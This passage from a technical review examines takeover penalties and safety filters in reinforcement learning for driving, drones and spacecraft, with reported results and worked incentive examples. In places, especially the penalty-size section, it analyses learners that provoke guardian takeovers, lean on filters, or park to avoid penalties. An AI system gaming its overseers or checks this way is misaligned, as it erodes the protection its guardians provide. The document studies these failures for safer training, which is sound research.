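The complete method reached 91% success and cut the safety cost from 0.31 to 0.16 per drive. That improvement required 19 times as much additional practice and about 140 more crashes in training. The switch to the reward temporarily lowered performance by 70% without the human-guided policy as a guardian, by 50% when the program compared only average returns, and by 20% with the confidence test.

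The second policy is not penalized when the human-guided policy takes over. The paper doesn't report a success rate for the second policy alone, so the 91% success rate doesn't show how much it relies on the human-guided policy.

### Training on real roads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use the distributional labels without the second stage and call the method human-guided distributional soft actor-critic (H-DSAC). It has no task reward and no separate takeover cost. Its MetaDrive results exactly match those of distributional proxy value propagation, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment.

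The new evidence comes from a vehicle driven on Tianjin University's campus roads. Laser sensors measured the distance to surrounding objects, and the program converted the distances into 240 numbers like those in MetaDrive. A human could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is nearly three hours, although the paper reports about two.

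Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose sharply at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and fell again by 60,000. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help. The temporary rise shows that the takeover rate depends on the traffic as well as on the learner.

The trained vehicle completed its training route and, on a second route, handled an obstacle, a parked vehicle and a busy intersection. The paper doesn't report a success rate over repeated drives or compare its method with others on the road. The trial shows that a car can learn from these labels in real traffic, but not that the −1 label was necessary.

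### Predicting where the rejected action would have led

Other recent work uses takeovers without assigning fixed values to driving actions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a similar value network to predict when a human would step in, so the robot can ask for help. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) instead predicts the states that a rejected action would have led to.

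Their program repeats the rejected action for a few steps in the simulator or in a simple model of the car's motion. It then assumes that the human would prefer the same correction in the first four predicted states. For each of these states $\tilde s$, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\log\pi_L(a_G\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_L(a_L\mid\tilde s)\Bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss makes the human's action more likely than the rejected one. A separate term trains the policy to imitate the human's driving. The method has no value network or separate takeover cost, so the penalty acts directly on the probability of the rejected action.

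After only 10,000 training steps with a real human, this method completed 76% of test drives, and the human drove 29% of the steps. Proxy value propagation completed 46%, with the human driving 49%. It did much better in other studies, after 40,000 or 50,000 steps, so it seems to need more training.

Cai and colleagues also tested how much the rejected actions contributed, with a trained policy as the guardian. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives and imitation alone in 42%. When they kept the predicted states but replaced each rejected action with a random one, success was 38%, so the learner benefited from avoiding the specific actions that the guardian had overridden. The learner also needed to imitate the guardian's driving directly, because without the imitation term it completed 4% of its drives.

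## Penalties for corrections by rule-based guardians

A rule-based guardian always responds the same way to the same state and proposed action. Unlike people, who step in late, it can check every proposal before the car executes it, so the penalty can apply to the exact step that caused the takeover. Takeovers require no human effort, and the learner can practice for millions of steps. The guardian also has access to both the proposed and the executed action, so it can measure the size of each correction.

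Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a program with a sound model of the system never accepts an unsafe action, but may reject safe ones it can't verify. Penalizing corrections can therefore discourage some safe driving, even when the guardian is consistent.

### How safety programs correct actions

Researchers call such a program a safety filter, a shield or run time assurance. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three designs. Action replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a different action, such as a backup controller's emergency braking. Action projection changes the proposal as little as possible:

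$$\hat a=\arg\min_{a\ \text{safe}}\ \lVert a-a_L\rVert$$

Action masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, which leaves no individual correction to penalize.

A learner can come to depend on a projection filter without learning from its corrections. Suppose a car is near the right edge of the road, and the filter lets it steer at most 0.1 to the right, on a scale where full lock is 1. Whether the learner proposes 0.15 or 0.9, the car steers 0.1 and gets the same reward. If the training program stores the step under the proposed action, both proposals get the same value. Training then gives the learner no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, even though 0.9 would take the car off the road without the filter.

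### Constant and distance-based charges

The simplest charge subtracts a constant $c$ from the reward whenever the filter overrides the learner. The alternative grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions:

$$\tilde r=r-c\,I\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tilde r=r-\alpha\,\lVert a_L-\hat a\rVert$$

Some methods square the distance. For the car at the road's edge, with $c=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the charges are:

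| Proposed steering | Executed steering | Constant charge | Distance charge | Squared-distance charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The constant penalty stays the same when a learner improves from 0.9 to 0.3, because 0.3 is still above the limit. The distance penalties shrink with each step toward the limit. But the squared penalty is almost zero near the limit, so it does little to stop a learner from constantly relying on the filter for small corrections.

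The penalties also differ in how much caution they encourage. Suppose the learner's proposals vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the average is exactly 0.1, the filter corrects half of them. The constant penalty then averages 0.05 per step, and the squared penalty only about 0.001. Steering straight ahead on average would cut the constant penalty to about 0.002, so the constant penalty gives the learner a much stronger reason to keep its distance from the limit than the squared penalty does.

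Distance is less informative when the program replaces the action entirely. Suppose the car is accelerating at 0.5 and the program responds to any unsafe steering by straightening the wheel and braking fully. The distance is about 1.51 for a steering proposal of 0.15 and 1.75 for 0.9. The penalty mostly reflects the change from accelerating to braking, so a constant penalty would be nearly as informative.

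In theory, a very small penalty is enough for a projection filter, because the learner can always get the same result without the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself. A perfect learner would therefore never need a correction. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, make a similar argument but caution that this is not guaranteed in real training. The argument is weaker for a human guardian who keeps control for many steps, because the learner would have to match the whole recovery, not just one action.

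### Training with and without a charge

The controlled comparisons come from pendulums, drones and simulated spacecraft, not from driving. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated drone, with ten random seeds each. On the drone task, a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections, for both replacement and projection. The filtered learners also received more reward than the average learner without a filter. These results come from training with the filter on, so they don't show how the learners would fly without it.

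The same study tried storing the executed action instead of the proposed one, without a penalty. This helped with projection but hurt with replacement, especially for proximal policy optimization. That algorithm assumes that its current policy chose the stored actions, and replacement violates this assumption more severely because it changes actions more.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested learners with the safety program both on and off. The study trained 880 learners, ten for each combination of task, algorithm and safety setup. In the main task, a spacecraft had to dock gently with another while staying under a speed limit that tightened as it approached. Some of the safety programs handed control to a backup controller when the spacecraft was about to break the limit. One of these used precomputed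 limits, and another simulated the backup controller to check whether the spacecraft could still recover.

| Task and safety program | Charge in training | Success, program on | Success, program off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, precomputed limits | No | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 2D docking, simulated recovery | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking, simulated recovery | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
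| | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

These learners used proximal policy optimization. In 2D docking with simulated recovery, the penalty cut reliance on the guardian from 58 percentage points to 27, but it also lowered success with the guardian on from 92% to 73%. Each condition had ten learners, so two failed training runs could account for most of that drop. The reported spreads match what individual test flights would produce, so they are little help in judging how much the learners differed.

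With precomputed limits, success rates are a poor measure of how much a learner relies on the program. The learner trained without a penalty docked almost as often alone as with the program on, but alone it broke the speed limit on about 155 of its 230 steps. With the program on, it needed 242 corrections per flight. The learner trained with a penalty needed about one, and alone it broke the limit about once per flight. It also took twice as long to dock, 710 steps instead of 349, because it stayed below the limit that the other learner kept reaching.

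The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing corrections. Hamilton and colleagues list a penalty of 0.001 per corrected step, but the same training runs had a penalty of at least 0.1 for speeding. The reported returns fit a penalty of about 0.1 per corrected step, so the speeding penalty probably accounts for most of the effect.

Reducing corrections also didn't always produce a better learner. With soft actor-critic and precomputed limits, the penalty reduced corrections from 148 to 25 per flight, but the spacecraft almost never docked either way. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the rewards were designed for the other algorithm. In the pendulum task, neither algorithm needed many corrections by the end of training, even without a penalty.

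Overall, they got the most consistent results by training without the safety program and penalizing actual violations. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend using the program and penalizing the learner for its corrections. The distinction matters for driving because a learner can crash harmlessly in a simulator but not on a road.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. A safety filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe path available. The researchers multiplied the squared size of each correction by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. They repeated the training five times. With a weight of 1, the drone scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. A weight of 10 eliminated the difference in average score,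 but the drone still broke its limits without the filter.

The drone trained without the filter or the penalty showed the opposite pattern, scoring 222 alone but 200 with the filter on, because it hadn't learned to allow for the corrections. The filtered drone also began each practice flight from a safe state, so its 7% advantage with the filter on can't all come from the penalty. In a separate ablation, the penalty increased the score and made the controls smoother, but the benefit depended on the penalty's weight.

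In tests on a real drone, again with the filter on, the full method scored 316 out of 375. A drone trained without the filter scored 264, or 312 if its training penalized violations. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without penalizing corrections.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) provides less direct evidence. Its controllers learn both what to do and how long to wait before the next decision. They performed worse on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone when the safety program and its penalty were removed together, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the program from that of the penalty.

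Several driving methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey also penalize corrections. They include an adaptive cruise controller and a highway-driving method that its developers also tried on a physical model race car. The survey doesn't compare these methods with versions that have no penalty.

### Distance rules in expert-guided driving

Expert-guided policy optimization tests fixed rules in driving, but only for deciding when the guardian takes over. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the distance rule triggered a takeover when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. This rule cut success from 85% to 57%. The learner's safety cost also rose from 0.56 to 0.91 per drive, although the spread of 0.60 between runs makes that increase uncertain.

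Peng and colleagues explain the drop by saying that such rules can't cover every danger. A distance rule treats a car 5 meters ahead the same whether the gap is steady or closing quickly. If the rule triggers only once the gap is small, it triggers after the learner should have braked.

The rule also gives the learner less information than the likelihood test because it responds to the car's position instead of the proposed action. Its consistent timing helps only if it identifies the mistake, and it can trigger a takeover even when the learner is already steering away. A penalty on the proposed action would then discourage the right response, much as a late human takeover can.

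### A traffic model behind a human guardian

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, a rule-based driver backs up a human guardian. It uses the intelligent driver model to control speed and the MOBIL model to decide when to change lanes. MOBIL weighs the acceleration the car would gain against the effect on the drivers behind.

The human alone decides when a takeover begins. During the takeover, a group of value networks estimates the values of the human's action and the traffic model's. The car executes the human's action if its value is higher by a set margin, and the traffic model's otherwise. The researchers train these networks beforehand, by default on human driving.

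The takeover penalty works as in copilot optimization, except that it compares the learner's proposed action with the one the car executes, either the human's or the traffic model's. The traffic model can therefore correct a poor human action and change the resulting penalty. It can't help if the human fails to take over, because it never starts a takeover.

In MetaDrive, the traffic model alone completed only 31% of test drives, often getting stuck behind broken-down cars, cones and roadblocks. It was still useful as a backup:

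| Training method | Crash cost during training | Success rate alone | Safety cost per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with traffic model | 17 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same method without traffic model | 39 | 0.73 | 1.48 |
| Copilot optimization | 37 | 0.82 | 1.45 |

The benefit was larger with guardians who had less than an hour of practice in the simulator. Their learners completed 83% of drives with the new method and 75% with copilot optimization, and the crash cost during training fell from 166 to 35. The car used the human's action in 60–70% of interventions with experienced guardians, but with inexperienced ones that share fell almost to zero by about 25,000 steps. After that, the penalty mostly measured disagreement with the traffic model, even though a human had started the takeover.

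In a single run, removing the part of the method that limits takeovers reduced success from 85% to 32% and raised the safety cost to 3.67. The drop is severe, but milder than the complete failures in the earlier driving ablations.

The paper also argues that its method will perform at least as well as the traffic model. That argument depends on the value networks ranking the two actions correctly. It applies to the combined driving of the human and the traffic model, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner will drive as well alone.

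### When the safety program stays on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that the learner will depend on the safety filter, because a learner whose filter is always on never has to drive alone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training can focus on the task, leave safety to the filter, and still reach the best performance that the safety limits allow. However, a filter that also rejects safe actions could rule out the best way to drive.

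Penalizing corrections can also make the learner too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative safety program could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever. A penalty would make this more likely, because the learner would avoid even approaching the program's limits. The slower docking in Hamilton and colleagues' experiment is a mild example of this caution.

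The argument for a penalty is that training can find a policy very different from the best possible one. With the guardian on, the penalty improved results in Krasowski and colleagues' drone task and raised success in 3D docking from 50% to 89%. A penalty can also make the ride smoother. A learner that ignores the guardian may keep pushing against a limit while the guardian pushes back, which makes the controls oscillate. In a car, passengers would feel this as jerky steering or braking.

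The filter's guarantees also depend on an accurate model of the car and on sensor errors staying within known bounds. If a sensor gives the wrong distance to the car ahead, a learner that normally brakes in time still has some protection, unlike one that waits for the filter to intervene.

A penalty is therefore not strictly necessary when the guardian stays on, but it is often worth using. The drop from 92% to 73% in 2D docking is a reason to train learners with and without the penalty and compare them with the guardian running. If the guardian might fail or be switched off, the learner also needs testing without it, since even the drone trained with a penalty of weight 1 could barely fly its course alone.

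## How the size of the penalty trades takeovers against driving performance

A takeover penalty can be too small to stop the learner from provoking takeovers, or so large that the learner stops driving. The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. At each step, the learner's own driving earns 1 point, the guardian's earns 1.2 and parking earns 0. Each step the guardian drives costs $\lambda$ points. In honest driving, the learner does its best, and the guardian still overrides a share $p$ of its steps. The guardian leaves a parked car alone. The average points per step are then

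$$\text{honest driving: } 1+0.2p-\lambda p,\qquad \text{provoking takeovers: } 1.2-\lambda,\qquad \text{parking: } 0$$

Honest driving beats provoking takeovers when $(1-p)(\lambda-0.2)>0$, which means that $\lambda$ must be above 0.2, however skilled the learner is. It beats parking when

$$\lambda<\frac{1+0.2p}{p}$$

This upper limit is 10.2 for a skilled learner with $p=0.1$, but only about 1.3 for a beginner with $p=0.9$.

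| Penalty $\lambda$ | Honest driving, skilled learner | Honest driving, beginner | Provoking takeovers | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | −3.32 | −3.80 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.98 | −16.82 | −18.80 | 0 |

A penalty of 1 keeps both the beginner and the skilled learner driving, while a penalty of 5 suits the skilled learner but makes the beginner park. A parked beginner gets no practice, so it never becomes skilled enough for the higher penalty to suit it. Something similar may have happened when Li and colleagues applied a constant penalty of 1 per takeover and the car stayed at its starting point.

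The penalty has an upper limit only if the guardian lets the car stand still. If the guardian also overrides a parked learner, parking is penalized as much as any other behavior that provokes takeovers. In expert-guided policy optimization, the switch triggers a takeover when the learner stands still where the expert would be unlikely to stop. That may help explain why Peng and colleagues' learner kept driving, although their controller can set a very large penalty early in training.

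### What a tighter budget costs

In the same example, suppose the learner has $p=0.1$ and a takeover budget lets the guardian drive at most a share $c$ of all steps. If $c$ is below 0.1, honest driving exceeds the budget, so the learner has to park some of the time and earns $10.2c$ points per step. If $c$ is above 0.1, the learner can use the rest of the budget to provoke takeovers and earns $1+0.2c$ points per step.

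| Budget | Best behavior within the budget | Points per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Drives half the time and parks half the time | 0.51 |
| 10% | Drives honestly throughout | 1.02 |
| 20% | Drives honestly 89% of the time and provokes takeovers for the rest | 1.04 |

Tightening the takeover budget from 20% to 10% barely reduces performance, but tightening it from 10% to 5% halves performance. The slopes on either side of 10% are 0.2 and 10.2, the same two limits as before, because the right penalty for a takeover step equals the reward that one more such step would bring.

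The best budget in this example is therefore the share of steps on which an honest learner still needs help. The designer doesn't know that share in advance, and it should fall as the learner improves.

### When a takeover ends the learner's episode

The lower limit of 0.2 exists because the learner gets credit for the guardian's better driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) removes that credit with a method called SAILR. When the guardian takes over to keep the robot safe, the training program ends the learner's episode, records a negative final reward $R$ for the rejected action, and ignores any reward the guardian earns afterwards.

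The guardian has a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking, and an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the backup policy takes over after action $a$. It rejects an action if

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the backup policy acts immediately, and $\eta$ is the extra risk the guardian tolerates. If a crash is equally likely whatever the car does, the guardian doesn't intervene, because its backup policy would be no safer. The rule also accepts at least one action in every state, since the safest action can't be riskier than the backup policy.

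If every state offers an acceptable action and rewards are never negative, the guardian never overrides an optimal learner, however small the penalty. Any learner that the guardian sometimes overrides could do better by replacing each rejected action with an accepted one. It would keep all the rewards it earned before a takeover, avoid the penalty and might earn more afterwards.

Real training stops short of the optimum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of points by which the trained learner falls short in the penalized training problem. Let $P^*$ be the chance that the guardian would override the best policy, with later takeovers counting less. For the learner driving alone, Wagener and colleagues prove that

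$$\text{performance loss}\ \le\ \Bigl(|R|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)P^*+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{added risk}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{|R|}$$

The performance loss is relative to the best policy, in discounted reward. The added risk is relative to the learner and guardian together.

The first limit arises because, when the guardian would override the best policy, training subtracts $|R|$ from that policy's score and cuts off its later rewards, which are worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. A worse policy that avoids takeovers may therefore score higher in training. The second limit holds because each takeover subtracts $|R|$ points, so a learner within $\varepsilon$ points of the optimum has at most an $\varepsilon/|R|$ chance of a takeover.

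Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $P^*=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the largest possible total is 100.

| Penalty $\lvert R\rvert$ | Limit on performance loss | Limit on added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101\times0.05+0.5=5.55$ | 0.5 |
| 100 | $200\times0.05+0.5=10.5$ | 0.005 |

The larger penalty cuts the risk limit by a factor of 100 and nearly doubles the limit on performance loss. This tradeoff looks favorable under the table's assumption that training error stays the same.

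### Training error can grow with the penalty

The error $\varepsilon$ includes points lost to the penalty. If a trained learner still has a 1% chance of a takeover, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.01 when $|R|$ is 1, and at least 1 when $|R|$ is 100. The limit on added risk is at least 0.01 in both cases. A larger penalty therefore improves safety only if the learner responds by triggering fewer takeovers. Part of the remaining chance of a takeover may come from the randomness that many policies keep for exploration.

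Large penalties also make training noisier. With a 1% chance of a takeover, the penalty per episode has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when $|R|$ is 1 and about 10 when $|R|$ is 100. If the penalty is the main source of noise, the program needs 10,000 times as many episodes at the larger penalty to measure average reward with the same precision. Wagener and colleagues warn that this variance can disrupt learning, though their proof doesn't establish how quickly $\varepsilon$ grows.

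### States with no acceptable action

The guarantee fails if the guardian rejects every action in some state. In Wagener and colleagues' counterexample, the learner chooses between a safe state that earns nothing and a trap that earns 1 point on entry. The only action in the trap leads to an unsafe state, so the guardian overrides it. Entering the trap is worth $1-\gamma|R|$ points, so the learner does better by entering it if the penalty $|R|$ is below $1/\gamma$.

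At $\gamma=0.99$, that threshold is about 1.01. With a penalty of 1, the optimal learner always enters the trap, and without the guardian it always reaches the unsafe state.

A penalty of 2 would fix this example, but not one in which the takeover comes much later than the reward. If the delay is $T$ steps, $|R|$ has to exceed $1/\gamma^T$, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every delay. The threshold is 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps, about 150 for 500 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

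The same choice could arise if a car earned points for speed on the way to a bend. Once it is going too fast, even full braking might not keep the guardian from taking over. To discourage speeding, the penalty would then have to outweigh all the points the car gained by it.

### SAILR in two simulated tasks

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot and a two-legged running robot called a half-cheetah. The point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay within a band half as wide as the circle. The half-cheetah earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The takeover penalty was 2 points for the point robot, which had ten training runs, and 0.1 points for the half-cheetah, which had eight.

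The experiments compared SAILR with three methods that limit risk through constrained optimization, two of which used a Lagrange multiplier. On the point robot, SAILR had fewer safety violations in training, and its learner earned more reward and was safer when tested alone. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training, and its learner's reward when tested alone was comparable to that of constrained policy optimization, one of the other three methods.

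The half-cheetah was also trained with two kinds of guardian. One predicted the robot's height a single step ahead and prevented every violation in training, but its learner was consistently unsafe without it. The other planned 16 steps ahead, and its learner was safe alone. Wagener and colleagues think the first guardian probably left some states with no acceptable action, even though they had narrowed its height range to avoid this.

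In experiments with both guardians, larger penalties made the learner safer when driving alone and taught it to be safe sooner, but it earned less reward. Any penalty above zero was enough to teach safe behavior with the guardian that planned ahead, while the other guardian required a relatively large one. Both results fit the theory.

### Measured sweeps of penalty size

Few studies vary only the size of the penalty, and very little of this evidence comes from driving. The main driving experiments compare a penalty with no penalty, or one form of penalty with another, as *HAIM-DRL* does.

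One recent driving method adjusts how readily the guardian takes over, instead of what a takeover costs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. Their guardian takes over when a cost for driving too close to other vehicles exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and then drives for the rest of the episode. After every 4,000 steps, the program changes the threshold:

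$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+0.5\,(r^*-\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recent takeover rate and $r^*$ is a reference rate the designer chooses. The program also keeps $\tau$ between zero and a maximum.

The reference rate is used to adjust the threshold for takeovers, but it doesn't cap how many occur. If the guardian drives 25% of steps and the reference is 5%, the threshold falls by 0.1, so the guardian steps in sooner. If it drives 1% of steps, the threshold rises by 0.02, giving the learner more freedom. A very low reference rate therefore keeps the guardian strict for longer. Huang and colleagues report a 75% lower crash rate than with proximal policy optimization under a safety limit. Their method also changed how the learner used the guardian's driving, so the comparison doesn't show how large the takeover penalty should be.

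The most informative numbers come from a drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who varied the weight on the safety filter's corrections over a thousandfold range. The highest possible score was 250.

| Correction weight | Score with filter | Score without filter | Roughness of controls with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 |
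| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 |

The penalty weight hardly affected the drone's score with the filter on, but it largely determined whether the drone could fly its course without the filter. Reliance fell from about 201 points at a weight of 0.1 to zero at 10. A designer who tested only with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, which is far too low for flying without it.

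The best weight for flying alone is less clear. A weight of 10 gave a slightly higher average score than 100, but its scores varied much more. Larger weights made the controls smoother and reduced safety violations when the filter was off. In training, a weight of 10 gave the fastest progress of the four weights.

On a real drone with the filter on, weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave scores of 314, 316 and 306 out of 375. The highest weight again gave the smoothest flight.

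The same study varied a penalty for safety violations in drones trained without a filter. When tested with the filter on, the drones scored 200 without a penalty, 210 with a penalty of 0.1, and 199 with a penalty of 1. Training didn't converge with penalties above 1. The useful range was narrower than for the correction penalty, but the two penalties aren't on the same scale.

*Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no clear difference between safety penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 in a pole-balancing task. All the learners with a safety shield became almost perfectly safe within ten episodes, which left little to penalize. The largest penalty was also only four times the smallest.

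How quickly a penalty adjusts can matter as much as its size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) includes a comparison method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier in response to rule violations. The researchers tried four step sizes for the multiplier, with three training runs each:

| Multiplier step size | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 0.002 |
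| 0.02 | 0.405 | 0.165 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.165 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The averages are close to 0.607, two thirds of it, one third of it and zero. Together with the standard errors, they suggest that each run either solved the task or failed completely, and that one more run failed at each larger step size. If so, larger steps made complete failure more likely, as crossing the parking limit does in the illustration, rather than making every learner slightly worse. With only three runs per setting, the exact failure rates are uncertain, and the penalties were for violations, not takeovers.

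### Fixed penalties, limits and budgets compared

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, compared ways of limiting takeovers, but their learner was the one taking over. It was an assistant that could override a simulated human pilot and was penalized for doing so. The tasks were landing a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander* and completing the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* They trained ten assistants for each setting and tested each one on 100 episodes.

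The *Lunar Lander* experiments used 13 fixed penalties, from 0 to 50 points. Larger penalties led to fewer takeovers and generally less reward. In a small grid world, raising the penalty first removed the takeovers with the smallest benefit. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and falling into water lost 10. With a high penalty, the assistant took over only when the pilot was about to enter the water, but with lower penalties it also corrected the pilot's route to the goal.

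Overall, fixed penalties best combined high reward with few takeovers. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the assistant achieved nearly the best reward while overriding 21% of the pilot's actions. But Tan and colleagues note that choosing the right penalty requires understanding the task's rewards well.

The self-adjusting penalty needs only a target takeover rate, which is easy to interpret. A target of 10% means the pilot should lose control no more than a tenth of the time. In practice, the assistant tended to take over often whatever the target, even when it was zero. It earned high rewards, but the method was unsuitable for pilots who wanted very little help. The update rule also encouraged the assistant to take over when its takeover rate was below the target.

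The third method set a strict limit on the number of takeovers per episode. Once the assistant had used them up, it couldn't override the pilot and was penalized for trying. This method never exceeded the limit, but it usually scored lower than the other two. It did especially badly with a pilot that repeated its previous action 80% of the time. That pilot took much longer to land, so the assistant needed more takeovers than the limit allowed.

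Drive length also matters for expert-guided policy optimization, because its controller counts takeover steps per episode. A budget of 20 steps is stricter on longer drives, since it covers 4% of a 500-step drive but only 1.3% of a 1,500-step drive.

Fixed charges, adjusted prices and bounded labels leave the designer with different choices:

| Form of penalty | What the designer chooses | If task rewards become ten times larger |
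|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | Its size and which steps incur it | The charge has to grow tenfold |
| Adjusted price | A takeover budget and the controller's gains | The budget can stay the same, but the gains have to grow |
| Bounded labels | The size of the labels and their balance with other training terms | Nothing changes if training uses no task reward; otherwise the labels may be too small |

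The number of steps that incur a fixed penalty matters as much as its size. Wu and colleagues subtract 10 points once, at the start of each takeover. In the illustration, the guardian earns 0.2 points per step more than the learner. Ignoring discounting, a single 10-point penalty outweighs the gain from provoking a takeover only if the guardian drives for fewer than 50 steps. A penalty of more than 0.2 points on every takeover step outweighs the gain however long the takeover lasts, but it also penalizes a beginner much more heavily for long rescues.

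Adjusting the penalty to meet a limit on takeovers spares the designer from guessing how much to penalize each one, but the designer still has to guess how few takeovers are achievable. If the limit is too low, the penalty can rise until the learner stops driving. If it is too high, the learner has no incentive to stop provoking the remaining takeovers. Starting with a high limit and lowering it as the learner improves would make sense, but the original expert-guided experiments kept the limit fixed.

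Bounded labels need the least tuning when there is no task reward. Rescaling both labels in Peng, Mo and colleagues' proxy value propagation doesn't change which action is best, so the designer can't use the size of the labels to trade more takeovers for faster driving. That trade-off depends mainly on when the guardian steps in and how it drives.

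## What the penalty teaches when the guardian is late, cautious or wrong

A takeover penalty lowers the value of any action the guardian overrides, even if the action was not a mistake. Suppose each takeover subtracts 10 points from the learner's reward, and an overcautious guardian overrides 90% of its attempts to pass other vehicles. Each attempt loses 9 points on average, so the learner will stay behind a slow truck unless passing earns more than that. The takeover rate falls, as intended, but the learner drives worse. Wagener and colleagues' limit on performance loss accounts for this, since it grows with the chance that the guardian would override the best policy.

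The harm depends on whether the guardian takes over at the right moments but drives badly, or drives well but takes over late or too readily.

### Weak experts in expert-guided training

Peng and colleagues trained their main learner with a guardian that completed 86% of its drives. They also tried two earlier, weaker versions of that guardian, with success rates of 60% and 30%. With the weaker guardians, the learner had a higher safety cost in training and earned a lower return. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no final scores.

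Their theorem predicts the extra danger in training, because its limit on training risk is proportional to the guardian's error rate. As a rough illustration, assume that every failed drive comes from one unsafe action and that drives last 500 steps. A guardian with 86% success then errs about once in 3,300 steps, compared with once in 980 for a guardian with 60% success and once in 415 for one with 30%. The limit on training risk would be about eight times as high for the weakest guardian as for the best.

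Peng and colleagues suggest that immature guardians cause chaotic takeovers, which disrupt the learner's exploration. A more specific explanation is that the likelihood test accepts only actions the guardian would be fairly likely to choose, so a guardian that takes bends badly will reject a learner that takes them well. Each rejection uses up some of the takeover budget and raises the penalty for disagreeing. The task reward encourages good driving, but a penalty that rises by about 5 points for every step over budget can easily outweigh it. The conservative term also favors the guardian's actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the penalty.

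### Taking over only when the guardian expects to do better

Xue and colleagues describe a car coming up behind a slow vehicle, where the learner would overtake but the guardian would stay behind. A switch that checks whether the two agree blocks the move every time, so the learner never completes an overtake during training.

Their 2023 method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, compares expected rewards instead of actions. The guardian takes over if

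$$V_G(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_L}\bigl[Q_G(s,a)\bigr]>\varepsilon$$

Here $V_G(s)$ is the reward the guardian expects if it drives from now on. $Q_G(s,a)$ is the reward it expects if the learner takes one action first and the guardian drives afterwards. In the driving experiments, the threshold $\varepsilon$ was 1.2 points. If the guardian expects 60 points from following the slow vehicle and 59.5 after the learner begins to change lanes, the learner keeps control. If the learner's action would steer the car toward a barrier and reduce the expected reward to 40, the guardian takes over.

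The estimate covers only one learner action ahead, so if the guardian never overtakes, the estimate omits the time that a completed overtake would save. The learner can still complete one because the switch allows it to lose up to 1.2 expected points at each step. Once the learner is alongside the slow vehicle, driving on may be the guardian's best option too.

Value estimates are unreliable in situations the guardian has rarely seen. Xue and colleagues therefore let the guardian drive for 50,000 steps beforehand, with random noise added to its actions, and trained ten value networks on the resulting data. The guardian also takes over when the ten networks' estimates for the learner's action differ too much.

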